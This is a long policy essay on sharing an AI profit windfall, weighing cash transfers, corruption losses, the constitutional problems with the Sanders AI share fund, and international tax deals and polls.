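The United Nations has no single figure because it could spend the money in many ways. If it gave food to people in extreme poverty and lost 30% on the way, each dollar would do about 21 times as much good as a dollar in a typical American's hands. If it spent the money on hiring more well-paid officials in New York, each dollar might do less good than it would in the American's hands. The best shared projects could do more good than any cash payment, as the campaign against smallpox did. But $350 billion is about five times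 the income of the whole UN system, and nobody knows whether it could find enough projects of that quality.

### How much would have to go missing

A dollar is worth 30 times as much to someone in extreme poverty as to a typical American, so a payment to the American would do more good only if over 97% of the money for the poorer person were lost on the way. For an equal payment to everyone on Earth, the break-even loss would be about 89%. If the value of money followed the square root of income, the break-even loss for people in extreme poverty would be 82%.

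GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people by mobile phone, gets more than 80 cents of each dollar to them in its African programmes. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, some of its staff stole about $900,000 in 2022 by keeping control of the SIM cards meant for recipients. The loss was large for the families affected, but a small part of what the charity delivered that year.

Some governments have lost much more. The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson compared what Uganda's government sent to its primary schools in the early 1990s with what the schools received. On average, 13% arrived, and local officials kept or diverted most of the rest. Even with a loss of 87%, money for people in extreme poverty would do about four times as much good as a payment to a typical American. On the square-root assumption, it would do less good than the American payment. Uganda's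 government later began publishing the amounts in newspapers so that parents could complain, and the share that arrived rose above 80%, though other reforms probably helped.

This calculation counts stolen money as worth nothing, but it can do serious harm. An official who steals $1 million may buy a house in London or pay a militia. If the money pays a militia, a programme that loses 50% of its funds might do more harm than good, and comparing incomes would not show this.

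### Alaska's cash and Norway's services

Alaska has paid its oil-funded dividend to nearly all of its residents, including children, every year since 1982. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) studied whether the dividend made people work less. They couldn't compare recipients with other Alaskans, because almost all Alaskans received it. Instead, they combined data from other states into a "synthetic" Alaska that resembled the real one before 1982, then compared the two over the following years.

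The share of people with jobs was only 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, while the share who worked part-time was 1.8 points higher. Some people may have cut their hours, or people who would otherwise have stayed at home may have taken part-time jobs. Research on lottery winners implied that employment would fall by about 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu suspect employment held up because Alaskans spent their dividends locally, which led shops and restaurants to hire more staff.

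A national AI dividend might not have the same effect. Alaska's fund invests widely outside the state, so the dividend brings new spending into Alaska. If the US government took half the profits of American companies and shared them out, some of the money would only move from one American to another. The average Alaskan family also received just $3,900 a year, too little to show how many people would stop working if they could live on the payment.

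The dividend has clearly reduced poverty. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that it cut the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20% to 40%. Among Indigenous people in rural areas, the poverty rate fell from 28% to less than 22%. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell by only 0.02, because rich and poor receive the same amount. Berman compares incomes with and without the payment, assuming people would have earned the same either way. Jones and Marinescu's result makes that assumption fairly safe.

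An equal payment is an expensive way to reduce poverty in a rich place. *UAA research shows impact of PFD on poverty rates in Alaska* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016) reports Berman's calculation that cutting every dividend by $1,000 would leave another 12,000 to 15,000 people below the poverty line. About 660,000 people receive the dividend, so that $1,000 costs about $660 million a year. This is at least $44,000 for each person it keeps above the line, because most of the money goes to people who were not poor.

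Politicians have taken a growing share of Alaska's dividend money. Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the dividend in 2016. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could ignore the formula in state law because it isn't in the constitution (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). In 2026 Alaskans received $1,200, a $1,000 dividend plus $200 of energy relief (KSTK, 2026). Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, calculates in *The Friday column* that the formula would have given them about $3,900. When Walker ran for governor again, he proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). That equals about eight years of payments at the 2026 rate, but less than three years under the formula.

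Each Alaskan therefore got 31 cents of every dollar the formula promised. The rest helped fund the state government. Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax, and the fund provides more than 60% of the general budget, including money for schools and police. But Berman, whom Keithley quotes, has called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Losing $2,700 takes 27% of a $10,000 income but only 1% of a $270,000 income.

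Cutting services would also hurt. The University of Alaska Anchorage research institute ISER (2026) estimates that Alaska would lose 375 jobs if it saved $100 million by paying smaller dividends, and 1,076 if it saved the same amount through a broad spending cut. Income would fall by $111 million with smaller dividends and $112 million with the spending cut. These estimates come from an economic model, not observed cuts, and they leave out effects on what children learn at school or how quickly the police arrive.

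Norway's oil fund, which pays for services instead of dividends, held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is roughly $2.5 trillion, or about $440,000 for each Norwegian. Under a guideline that the main parties accept, the government may spend about 3% of the fund a year over time, now about $13,000 per person. The fund invests only abroad, partly to keep the oil money from pushing up prices in Norway's small economy.

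The guideline also protects services from bad years in the markets. The fund lost 278 billion kroner ($31 billion) on its investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). The loss came to about $5,500 per Norwegian, but it didn't force hospitals to send patients home.

Norway's success doesn't prove that services do more good than cash. The country already had honest officials and a generous welfare state when the oil money arrived, and nobody has tried paying half its people a dividend to compare the results. In a country where officials steal most of the school budget, parents might do better with the cash.

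### GiveDirectly's trials in Kenya

Researchers have tested cash payments most thoroughly in Kenya. Between 2014 and 2017, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya County, in the west of the country. The economists Dennis Egger, Edward Miguel and colleagues used a lottery to decide which of 653 villages would receive money. They also varied how many villages in each area did, to measure the effects on neighbours who got nothing.

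The payments were worth about 15% of the area's yearly output. A year and a half later, the recipients were living noticeably better, and so were their neighbours, because the recipients had spent much of the money in local shops and on local labour. Each dollar raised the area's output by about $2.50. Prices rose by only around 0.1%, perhaps because shopkeepers and millers had room to serve more customers.

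Researchers later interviewed families in the same area about births and deaths. Deaths before age one had fallen by nearly half in families that received the money. The effect was largest when the money came around the time of the birth and the family lived near a hospital, so the cash seems to have worked partly by letting women rest in late pregnancy and pay for a safe delivery. The money probably would have saved far fewer children in a place with no doctors.

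A second trial tests how best to pay people. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues randomly assigned 295 Kenyan villages to four groups. Every adult in the first group receives about $22 a month for 12 years. Adults in the second received the same monthly amount for two years, and those in the third got about $500 all at once. The fourth group received nothing.

After about two years, people given a lump sum had started more businesses than those given a similar amount monthly. People who expected 12 years of income also invested more, often by joining savings clubs in which members take turns collecting everyone's contributions. None of the groups worked less overall, though some people left paid jobs to work for themselves. So a payment can do more good when people trust it to continue, which is a reason to worry about a global dividend that depends on annual votes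 in Washington.

Recipients were chosen at random, so the trials are strong evidence about giving cash in poor villages, but they are weaker evidence about paying every poor person in Africa. A shopkeeper in Siaya could order more maize from the next county, where nobody had been given $1,000. If every county received money at once, the extra maize would have to come from larger harvests or from abroad.

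### $1,000 a month in the United States

The largest comparable American trial paid people much more but produced much smaller benefits. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their household incomes averaged about $30,000.

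The recipients spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more to friends and relatives. They reported less stress and less trouble affording food in the first year, but these benefits faded by the second. The researchers took blood samples and found no clear improvement in physical health. The study could have missed slow changes, since few people in their twenties and thirties become seriously ill within three years.

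In the first published results, recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. Most of the time they gained went to leisure. A mother who gives up a Saturday shift to be with her children has gained something, even if taxpayers might count the lost work as a loss. That work would also matter less if AI could do it.

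The results differ from Alaska's, where employment didn't fall. The American trial paid each person far more than Alaska does, and its recipients were scattered among millions of people, so their spending couldn't noticeably increase local hiring. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs, so a permanent income might lead more people to leave work.

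Sanders's $1,030 a year would be about a twelfth of the payment in this trial, so its effects on a typical American would probably be small. The money OpenResearch paid one person in a year could have given 12 Kenyan households $1,000 each. The two trials measured different things in different populations, so they can't confirm that a dollar is worth exactly 30 times as much in Kenya. But the contrast between fewer infant deaths in Kenya and a temporary drop in stress in the United States is about what the theory predicts.

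### Vouchers and the loss of an asset

People can lose the benefit of an asset even if it reaches them. In October 1992, Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. When the programme ended in 1994, a voucher sold for about $20. At that price, all of the roughly 150 million vouchers were worth about $3 billion, a tiny sum for a claim on much of Russian industry.

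Selling sometimes made sense. A pensioner whose savings had vanished in the inflation of 1992 may have needed food more than a share in a bankrupt tractor factory. If she sold a voucher worth $100 for $20, the buyer got 80% of its value, but the $20 was worth a great deal to her. A fund that paid her a dividend would have let her buy food without giving up the other $80.

Some of the oligarchs' largest fortunes came from a scheme in 1995 and 1996, after the cheap voucher sales that Yelizarova blames for their rise. The government borrowed money from a few well-connected bankers and, when it didn't repay, let them take over oil and metal companies cheaply. Managers had also gained control of many firms by buying shares from their workers. Better public information about vouchers would not have prevented the bankers' takeovers or the managers'.

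Czechoslovakia's vouchers, which she considers more successful, also had problems. Most people handed them to private investment funds, some of which promised to repay ten times the small registration fee within a year. Some of the managers then moved the companies' valuable assets into their own businesses, which happened so often that Czechs had a name for it, "tunnelling". People understood the scheme well enough to take part, but they couldn't watch the managers.

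Neither case shows how much a voucher plan would lose today, because both countries were changing almost everything else in their economies at the same time. A share in a listed company such as Anthropic has a public price, so a broker could not easily persuade its owner to sell it for a fifth of its value. Russia's experience is more relevant to claims on distant galaxies or on companies without a market price yet.

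### Oil-for-Food

The Oil-for-Food programme is the best-known case of corruption in a large fund under UN supervision. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN banned it from selling oil, and ordinary Iraqis went hungry. From 1996 the Security Council let Iraq sell oil again if the money went into an account that the UN controlled. The Iraqi government chose its customers and suppliers, and the UN checked the contracts.

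Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the programme. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Saddam Hussein's government had taken about $1.8 billion in illegal payments involving more than 2,000 companies. For example, a supplier might charge $110 for a tonne of wheat instead of $100 and secretly return the extra $10 to the government.

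The illegal payments came to about 3% of the oil sales, and the UN kept another 2.2% to cover its own costs. Both are far below the break-even loss of 97%. Food reached nearly the whole population, and by the UN's figures the daily ration rose from about 1,200 kilocalories to 2,200. Some critics of the UN wrongly cite the scandal as proof that most of the money vanished.

They have a better argument about harm. The kickbacks helped keep a brutal government in power, and so did the much larger sums it earned by smuggling oil outside the programme. Some suppliers also delivered spoiled food or poor medicine, which an estimate of stolen money doesn't include. The UN let the government choose its own buyers and suppliers because the Security Council wouldn't have agreed to the programme otherwise. A windfall fund that depended on the approval of powerful governments might have to accept similar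 terms.

The Oil-for-Food programme handled about $9 billion a year. Spending $350 billion a year would mean supervising almost 40 times as much, across many countries. The programme shows that the UN can feed a population through a hostile state, but not that it could keep losses as low at that scale.

### How the size of the windfall changes the answer

The best way to divide the money depends on how much there is. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) works out the cheapest practical way to reduce extreme poverty with cash. A fund that knew everyone's income could give each poor person exactly enough to reach the poverty line, but household surveys typically cover between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The researchers therefore trained a statistical model on the surveys to predict how poor a household is from things an official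 can check, such as what its house is made of. Households that look poorer receive more.

The model's estimates are sometimes wrong, because a widow with a good roof may have no income and a trader with a mud house may be doing well. To allow for these errors, the fund must pay 5.5 times as much as it would with perfect information, but that is still only 19% of the cost of paying everyone in the same countries a basic income. Across 23 countries with half of the world's poor, reducing the poverty rate from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year.

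Stanford GSB, the business school where one of the researchers works, puts the worldwide cost at roughly $318 billion a year, or 0.3% of world output. This figure is extrapolated from countries whose surveys are often several years old, leaves out the cost of delivery, and uses an older poverty line of $2.15 a day. In an earlier draft, Sahoo and colleagues calculated that the newer $3 line would raise the cost by half, which would bring the total to about $480 billion.

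| Money to share each year | Equal share for each person on Earth | Part needed to cut extreme poverty to 1% (older line) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.60 | More than 60 times the whole sum |
| $350 billion | $42 | 91% |
| $1.28 trillion (1% of world output) | $154 | 25% |
| $12.8 trillion (10% of world output) | $1,540 | 2.5% |

If the windfall were only $5 billion, an equal payment would be pointless, but it could give $1,000 each to about 5 million poor households or pay for a vaccine that nobody else would fund. The choice between paying the poorest and paying everyone equally is hardest at $350 billion, because ending extreme poverty would take almost all of the money by the older poverty line and more than all of it by the newer one.

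A $12.8 trillion fund could nearly end extreme poverty with less than 3% of its money. An equal payment to everyone on Earth would achieve much the same by itself, since $1,540 a year is more than $3 a day. The case for giving extra to the poorest would then weaken. Someone who started with $1,000 a year would have $2,540, and another dollar would be worth about 12 times as much to them as to an American with $30,000, compared with 30 times before the payment. That dollar might do more good for an American who had lost her job and had no other income.

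Such large payments could also raise prices. If the poorest 800 million people each received $440 a year, Malawi, where about 15 million people live in extreme poverty, would receive some $6.6 billion annually, around half the value of everything it produces. Farmers couldn't grow that much more food in one season. Malawi could import it, but as people exchanged their dollars for the local currency, that currency would probably rise, making Malawi's tobacco and tea more expensive for foreign buyers. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge both risks but leave them out of their estimate.

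Inflation could erode the value of a windfall paid out as cash. This happened quickly in Iran, which in 2011 began paying its people cash worth 29% of median family income to make up for cuts in fuel subsidies, according to Berman (2018). The payments were probably not the only cause of the inflation, since fuel prices had jumped and international sanctions were making imports more expensive. Iran was also paying in its own currency, which its central bank could print, whereas a global fund would send dollars that people could use to buy goods abroad.

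Only extreme inflation would make the payments do less good than the same money given to Americans. If prices in Malawi rose by 25%, each dollar would buy a fifth less, so it would still do about 24 times as much good as a dollar given to a typical American. Inflation is a greater danger to people who aren't paid. A Malawian family just above the poverty line would face the same higher prices without receiving anything, and might end up poorer than neighbours who were paid. Paying everyone in the poorest districts would protect such families, but it would cost more. The fund could also raise the payments over several years to give farmers and shopkeepers time to expand, but the people who most needed the money would have to wait for it.

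## Who could collect the money, and who would consent

A fund set up to make payments to Malawi will have nothing to pay unless someone with power over the profits hands them over. Shareholders are the easiest to pay, because existing law lets company directors pay them. Paying anyone else requires a new decision by a company or a government.

| Recipient | Who could move the money | Who else matters |
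|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | The company's directors | The host government, which must not seize the profits |
| Citizens of one country | The legislature by taxing, or a company by giving | Courts for a compulsory transfer, investors for a gift |
| Everyone on Earth | A donor, or a government that can tax the companies | Governments that could block or tax the payments |
| The United Nations | The same donors and governments | Member states, which decide how to spend the money |

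Gifts require the consent of the fewest people. One of Anthropic's founders could give shares to an American charity that pays families in Kenya without a vote by any legislature. Only a government with power over a company can force it to pay, and for most of the leading developers that government is the United States.

### Is taking half the shares a tax?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without "just compensation". *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026) argues that this rules out Senator Sanders's plan to put half of each AI company into a public fund. Somin thinks seizing half of a company's shares is seizing property, just as seizing half of someone's house would be.

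If the courts agreed, the Treasury would owe the shareholders the $7 trillion market value of the shares it took, and it would have to borrow that amount. At 4% interest, the loan would cost $280 billion a year. That would leave $70 billion of the planned $350 billion payout, or about $200 per American instead of $1,030.

Supporters answer that the transfer is a tax, and governments don't compensate people for taxes. The plan comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a law article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, which notes that Americans have sometimes paid taxes in goods. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tenth of oyster packers' empty shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for young oysters to grow on.

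A later case helps them less. To keep raisin prices up, the US government used to make growers set aside part of their crop, in one year 47% of it. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking and that the government could not demand the raisins as a condition of letting growers sell the rest across state lines, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The Court distinguished the two cases partly because Maryland's wild oysters had belonged to the state, while the raisins belonged to the growers.

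The shares look more like raisins than oysters, even though the Sanders bill describes AI as "a public resource". Maryland's law already treated the oysters as public when the packers bought them, but no law treated AI models that way when investors paid for them.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares to the public dilutes the old ones rather than confiscating them. But this would halve each old share's claim on the profits, so a judge who cared about the result might see little difference between the two.

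They think the biggest legal hurdle is whether shares are fungible, meaning that any one can stand in for another, as dollar bills can. Courts are more likely to treat a demand for money as a tax and a demand for a particular thing as a taking. A listed share is close to money because its owner can sell it within seconds at a known price, but no court has decided the question. Setting the debt in dollars might help, because "you owe $1 billion and may pay in shares" is much more like an ordinary tax than "you owe half of your company".

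The bill has other features of both a tax and a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, citing Glogower (2024), note that taxes usually fall on a broad group and pay for general needs, while a taking tends to single out one owner or one piece of property. The bill would cover every AI business above a certain revenue, and Congress could spend the proceeds on almost anything. But it would demand one specific kind of property from one industry.

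### The rule on direct taxes

A transfer that counts as a tax could still break another rule, which requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. West Virginia has about 0.5% of Americans, so if a $7 trillion levy were a direct tax, West Virginians would have to pay about $36 billion of it, although the state has no large AI company. No Congress would pass a tax that had to be divided this way.

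The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from the rule. Indirect taxes are also exempt. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore v. United States* (2024) describes these as taxes on activities or transactions, while direct taxes fall on persons or property. That is presumably why Sanders calls his levy an excise tax on AI "activity". But the amount collected would depend on the company's size, not on its activity or earnings in a year. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede in a footnote that people would probably see their tax as a tax on property if they judged it by its economic effect.

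In *Moore* the Court upheld a one-time tax on American shareholders' part of the profits that foreign companies had earned but not paid out. The government won narrowly. Zhang writes in *The Forgotten Income-Attribution Power* that four justices criticised the majority's reasoning. Glogower argues that nobody meant apportionment to obstruct taxes in this way and that the Court should read the rule narrowly again. He may be right about the history, but a tax on shares themselves would go much further than the tax in *Moore*.

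The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill in court. To defend it, the government would have to win on both the taking and the apportionment questions.

An extra income tax on very large profits would avoid both problems. Congress could, for example, charge 20% on any company's profits above $1.28 trillion a year, the threshold for a windfall. The tax would not give the government votes at shareholder meetings. Like any tax on profits, it would raise nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic while they were losing money, which is one reason Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer shares.

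Owning the shares would not guarantee much cash either. Directors decide whether a company pays a dividend, and a fund with exactly half of the votes could not replace them if all the other shareholders objected. In the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) calculates that the 5% a year Sanders has in mind is about ten times what technology shares typically pay. The fund could sell shares instead, but Cameron objects that it would then lose the votes meant to protect the public.

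Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a fund this large could sell shares regularly and keep its influence. That is true for a few years. If the fund started with 50% of a company and sold a twentieth of its holding every year, it would have about 30% after ten years. That is still a powerful stake, but the fund could no longer block a decision that all the other shareholders supported.

### Gifts from the companies

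If a company gives shares voluntarily, the government isn't taking them, but the company's other owners still pay for the gift. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion in June. If OpenAI issued enough new shares to give the government 5%, Microsoft's 27% stake would lose about $11.5 billion in value, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would lose about $11 billion. The Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so money meant for everyone would go to one country.

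Directors have a legal duty to look after the company and its shareholders, which makes large gifts risky. OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom than most because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. A director could also defend a gift as good for business, but the most obvious business benefit is friendlier treatment by the government, so a stronger business case would make the gift look more like a payment for favours.

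Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach a form of corruption in their article for the LPE Project. No company has publicly agreed to any terms, so it is too early to say what the government would give in return. Their practical objection is that a stake based on a contract with the Trump administration could disappear if this president or the next one renegotiated it, and the public would have no say.

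Fortune reported that the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to use a separate body with ties to the government. A gift made without Congress may therefore need its support later to last.

The plan was no firmer by October. In an interview that month, which Cameron quotes, President Trump was asked about taking a national share and replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Cameron also mentions a Washington Sun report that Altman had privately denied any plan to give away 5%. This account is second-hand, and OpenAI may have been keeping its options open.

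### Would the companies leave?

Critics told The Center Square that the Sanders bill would push AI companies offshore. Under the bill's anti-evasion rules, moving a company's legal headquarters would usually not be enough to escape the tax. Data centres are also hard to move, since a large one takes years to build and needs a power supply that few places have.

New companies are a bigger worry. A group of engineers could leave San Francisco and start a company in London, where they would keep all their shares. The bill applies to "any corporation" in the AI business, which literally includes foreign ones, but the Treasury could hardly make China's DeepSeek issue shares to Americans. It could keep such companies out of the American market, but American customers would then have fewer products to choose from.

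Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment and slow AI down. They consider this a smaller problem than the harm AI is already doing, and they call any forecast of the effect speculative. People who think AI is advancing too fast would welcome a slowdown, but it would also shrink the dividend, because a smaller industry pays less.

### What happened to the OECD tax deal

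Other countries' best hope of taxing American AI profits used to be an agreement that nearly 140 governments reached in 2021 through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Its first part would have let a country tax some of the profit that very large, very profitable foreign companies made from its residents, even if the companies had no office there. The countries where a company had customers would have divided the right to tax a quarter of its profit above 10% of revenue, in proportion to its sales in each.

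Even a successful deal would have left most of an AI windfall in the countries that already had it. Suppose an AI company reached the windfall threshold with a profit of $1.28 trillion on revenue of $2.5 trillion. Ten percent of revenue is $250 billion, which leaves $1.03 trillion of profit above the line. The customers' countries could tax a quarter of that, about $258 billion. If Kenya accounted for 0.1% of sales, it could tax $258 million, which at its 30% rate would raise about $77 million, or less than $1.50 per Kenyan.

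The deal did not succeed. The treaty for this part could take effect only if enough of the large companies' home countries joined, and the thresholds could not be met without the United States. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have had to approve, which was never likely. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States.

The second part, a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, survived in a weaker form. If a company booked $10 billion of profit in a country that charged only 5%, other countries could collect the missing $1 billion. Republicans in Congress threatened to raise taxes on investors from countries that did this to American companies. In June 2025 the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt companies with American parents from those top-up taxes, and in January 2026 the wider group of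 governments accepted the exemption.

A country can still apply the 15% minimum to profits that American companies book inside its borders. This helps Ireland, where many of them book profits, but hardly helps Kenya, where they book very little.

Some governments have taxed digital companies' local sales instead. Kenya charges foreign digital companies the equivalent of about 3% of their sales to Kenyans. But such taxes can bring retaliation, and a country that depends on American trade may not be able to keep them. Canada cancelled its digital tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

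### The UN tax convention

African governments had long complained that rich countries dominated tax talks at the OECD. They asked for negotiations at the United Nations, where each state has one vote. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved the outline of a tax convention by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The United States voted against it and walked out of the talks in February 2025.

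The remaining governments have until late 2027 to agree on a text, so as of December 2026 there is nothing to sign. Alongside the convention, they are negotiating a protocol on services sold across borders, which is the part most relevant to AI. The protocol might, for example, support a tax that customers withhold from their payments. If a bank in Manila owed an American AI company $1 million and the tax rate were 10%, the bank would send $900,000 to the company and $100,000 to the Philippine treasury.

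The Philippines can collect money this way without American help, because the bank is on its territory. Existing tax treaties limit such charges, however, and the AI company might pass the tax on to the bank by raising its price. The United States could also retaliate, as it did against Canada. A convention with many members would make retaliation harder, because it is harder to threaten a hundred countries at once than one, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

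### Aid budgets

Rich countries could share an AI windfall without any new treaty by giving more aid, but they have been giving less. According to preliminary OECD figures, aid fell by about 23% in 2025 after inflation, to roughly $174 billion. The United States closed its main aid agency and cut its aid by more than half. Britain plans to reduce its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, mainly to pay for defence.

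These cuts came in a year of record profits for American technology companies, so growing wealth does not automatically make a country more generous. Supporters of a global dividend can reply that a windfall would be new money, while aid competes with pensions and hospitals for existing taxes. But pensioners and hospitals would also want a share of the windfall, and their governments would have to listen to them before people abroad.

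### What people say they want

*What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, found that 69% of American adults favoured legislation to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Support was 82% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June 2026.

Verasight told a randomly chosen group of respondents that the plan was Sanders's. In that group, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. The 69% therefore comes from only part of the sample. If that part was half, its margin of error is about 4 points, compared with 2.8 for the whole survey.

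Verasight's description of the question mentions no costs, such as smaller pensions for people whose funds own AI shares. Some respondents may have mainly wanted to restrain the companies. In the same survey, 89% said AI companies should have to publish their safety tests, and 43% thought the companies' proposals for regulation were chiefly meant to benefit the companies. The poll is good evidence that the idea doesn't repel most voters, but weaker evidence that they would still support it after a year of advertising against it.

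The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the best evidence on what people elsewhere think about AI wealth, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project ran the survey with Yelizarova's organisation, the Windfall Trust, which favours sharing AI wealth. Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% of respondents chose the fact that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for the use of personal data.

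Respondents' answers about what form the benefits should take seem to conflict. If AI automated many jobs, 57% would want free public services for their own community, and only 10% would choose cash. But when asked how a global fund should deliver help, 67% wanted cash sent directly to people, and 9% wanted grants to governments or better public services.

The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Other answers fit this explanation, as some 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, and corruption was the most common worry about an AI wealth fund. A simpler explanation may be that people think a distant global fund would be bad at running schools but perfectly able to send money, even if they trust their own school.

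Most respondents were also willing to put need before equality. With a limited budget, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need rather than spread the money thinly, and 64% would begin in the poorest regions even if AI had not caused the poverty there. These answers support Yelizarova's plan to start with the poorest communities.

The survey's respondents don't represent the world's population. The project recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. Nearly all of them used AI at least weekly. The sample of 1,041 averages only about 16 people per country, too few to show what Kenyans or Peruvians think. Subsistence farmers without internet access, who might gain the most from a global fund, couldn't take part.

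Larger surveys have covered global redistribution in general. The economists Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch used answers from about 40,000 people in 20 countries, then questioned another 8,000 in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain. They told the second group about a plan to cap the world's carbon emissions, sell permits to emit, and pay the proceeds equally to every adult on Earth, about $30 a month each. They also gave the cost to a typical person in the respondent's country, which was $85 a month for an American. Even so, 54% of the Americans and 76% of the Europeans surveyed supported the plan.

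People may have said yes only to look generous. To test this, the researchers gave some respondents a list of policies and asked how many they supported, not which ones. Others got the same list with the global plan added. If the first group supported 1.5 policies on average and the second supported 2.0, about half of people support the added policy, and nobody has had to admit to opposing it. Support measured this way was no lower than when people answered directly. Support was only a few points lower when the researchers asked whether people would sign a petition to their head of government.

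The results make it hard to argue that voters in rich countries simply refuse to send money abroad, though a typical American might object either more or less to sharing AI profits than to this climate plan.

### Why support has not become law

People can support a policy without caring much about it. A voter who likes the Sanders fund will probably still choose a candidate because of prices, immigration or abortion. The companies' owners care a great deal about the fund. At the offer price, the bill would have cost Amazon about $110 billion of its stake in Anthropic. If the fund paid out 5% a year, an ordinary American would receive about $110 a year from its Anthropic shares.

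The owners can also afford to fight proposals they dislike. In 2025 AI investors and executives started a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so 41 senators can block one. Tax changes can pass with a simple majority under a special budget procedure, which is another advantage of taxing profits.

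Another problem with a global dividend is that most of the people who would gain from it can't vote in the country that would pay. Fabre's results suggest that a politician could propose one without losing many votes, but they don't show that doing so would win any. Few politicians take on powerful opponents for a policy that wins no votes.

The public may also prefer other ways to share the gains. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 52% of respondents preferred a society that guaranteed jobs with shorter hours, while 39% preferred one that guaranteed an income. Given these results, a politician might reasonably promise to protect jobs first and leave dividends for later.

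### Fix the claims now or wait?

Huang and Manning think it is dangerous to wait until the need for redistribution is obvious, because the owners of AI may by then be powerful enough to prevent it.

Agreement should also be easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of making $1 trillion. Promising a fifth of that has an expected cost of $20 billion today, but would cost $200 billion once the company has won. It is also fairer to investors if they know the rules before they put in their money.

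The case for waiting is that nobody knows who will earn the profits. The Congressional Research Service cites forecasts that investment in AI will total about $7.5 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Earlier booms in canals, railways and internet companies led to overinvestment and then a crash. Many of Britain's railway investors lost their money in the 1840s, although the country kept the railways. A fund that acquired shares in today's AI leaders could likewise end up with shares in the wrong companies.

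Huang and Manning's own example, Norway, suggests a way to deal with this. Norway claimed the resources under its part of the North Sea in 1963, before anyone found oil there. It didn't add a special tax on oil profits until 1975, after the price of oil quadrupled. Norway fixed its claim early but waited to set the rate until it could see how much there was to collect. It also had an advantage that no government has with AI, because the oil companies could not move the oil field to another country.

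A government could do something similar by passing a tax on any company's profits above a very high threshold, whatever the company sells. It would not need to guess whether the winner would be OpenAI, a drug company or a firm that doesn't exist yet, and no company would pay unless it earned a windfall. The case for waiting to choose particular companies is therefore not a reason to delay the rule.

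A later Congress could repeal such a tax, perhaps under pressure from the company that had just become liable. Shares would last longer if people held them in their own names, because the Fifth Amendment, which makes it hard to take shares from investors, would then protect the public in the same way. It would protect a government fund much less, because Congress can redirect money that the government already owns. Foreign shareholders would be protected too, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that the government must compensate citizens of friendly countries when it takes their property in the United States. A Kenyan with shares in an American AI company would therefore have a constitutional claim that a Kenyan relying on American aid would not.
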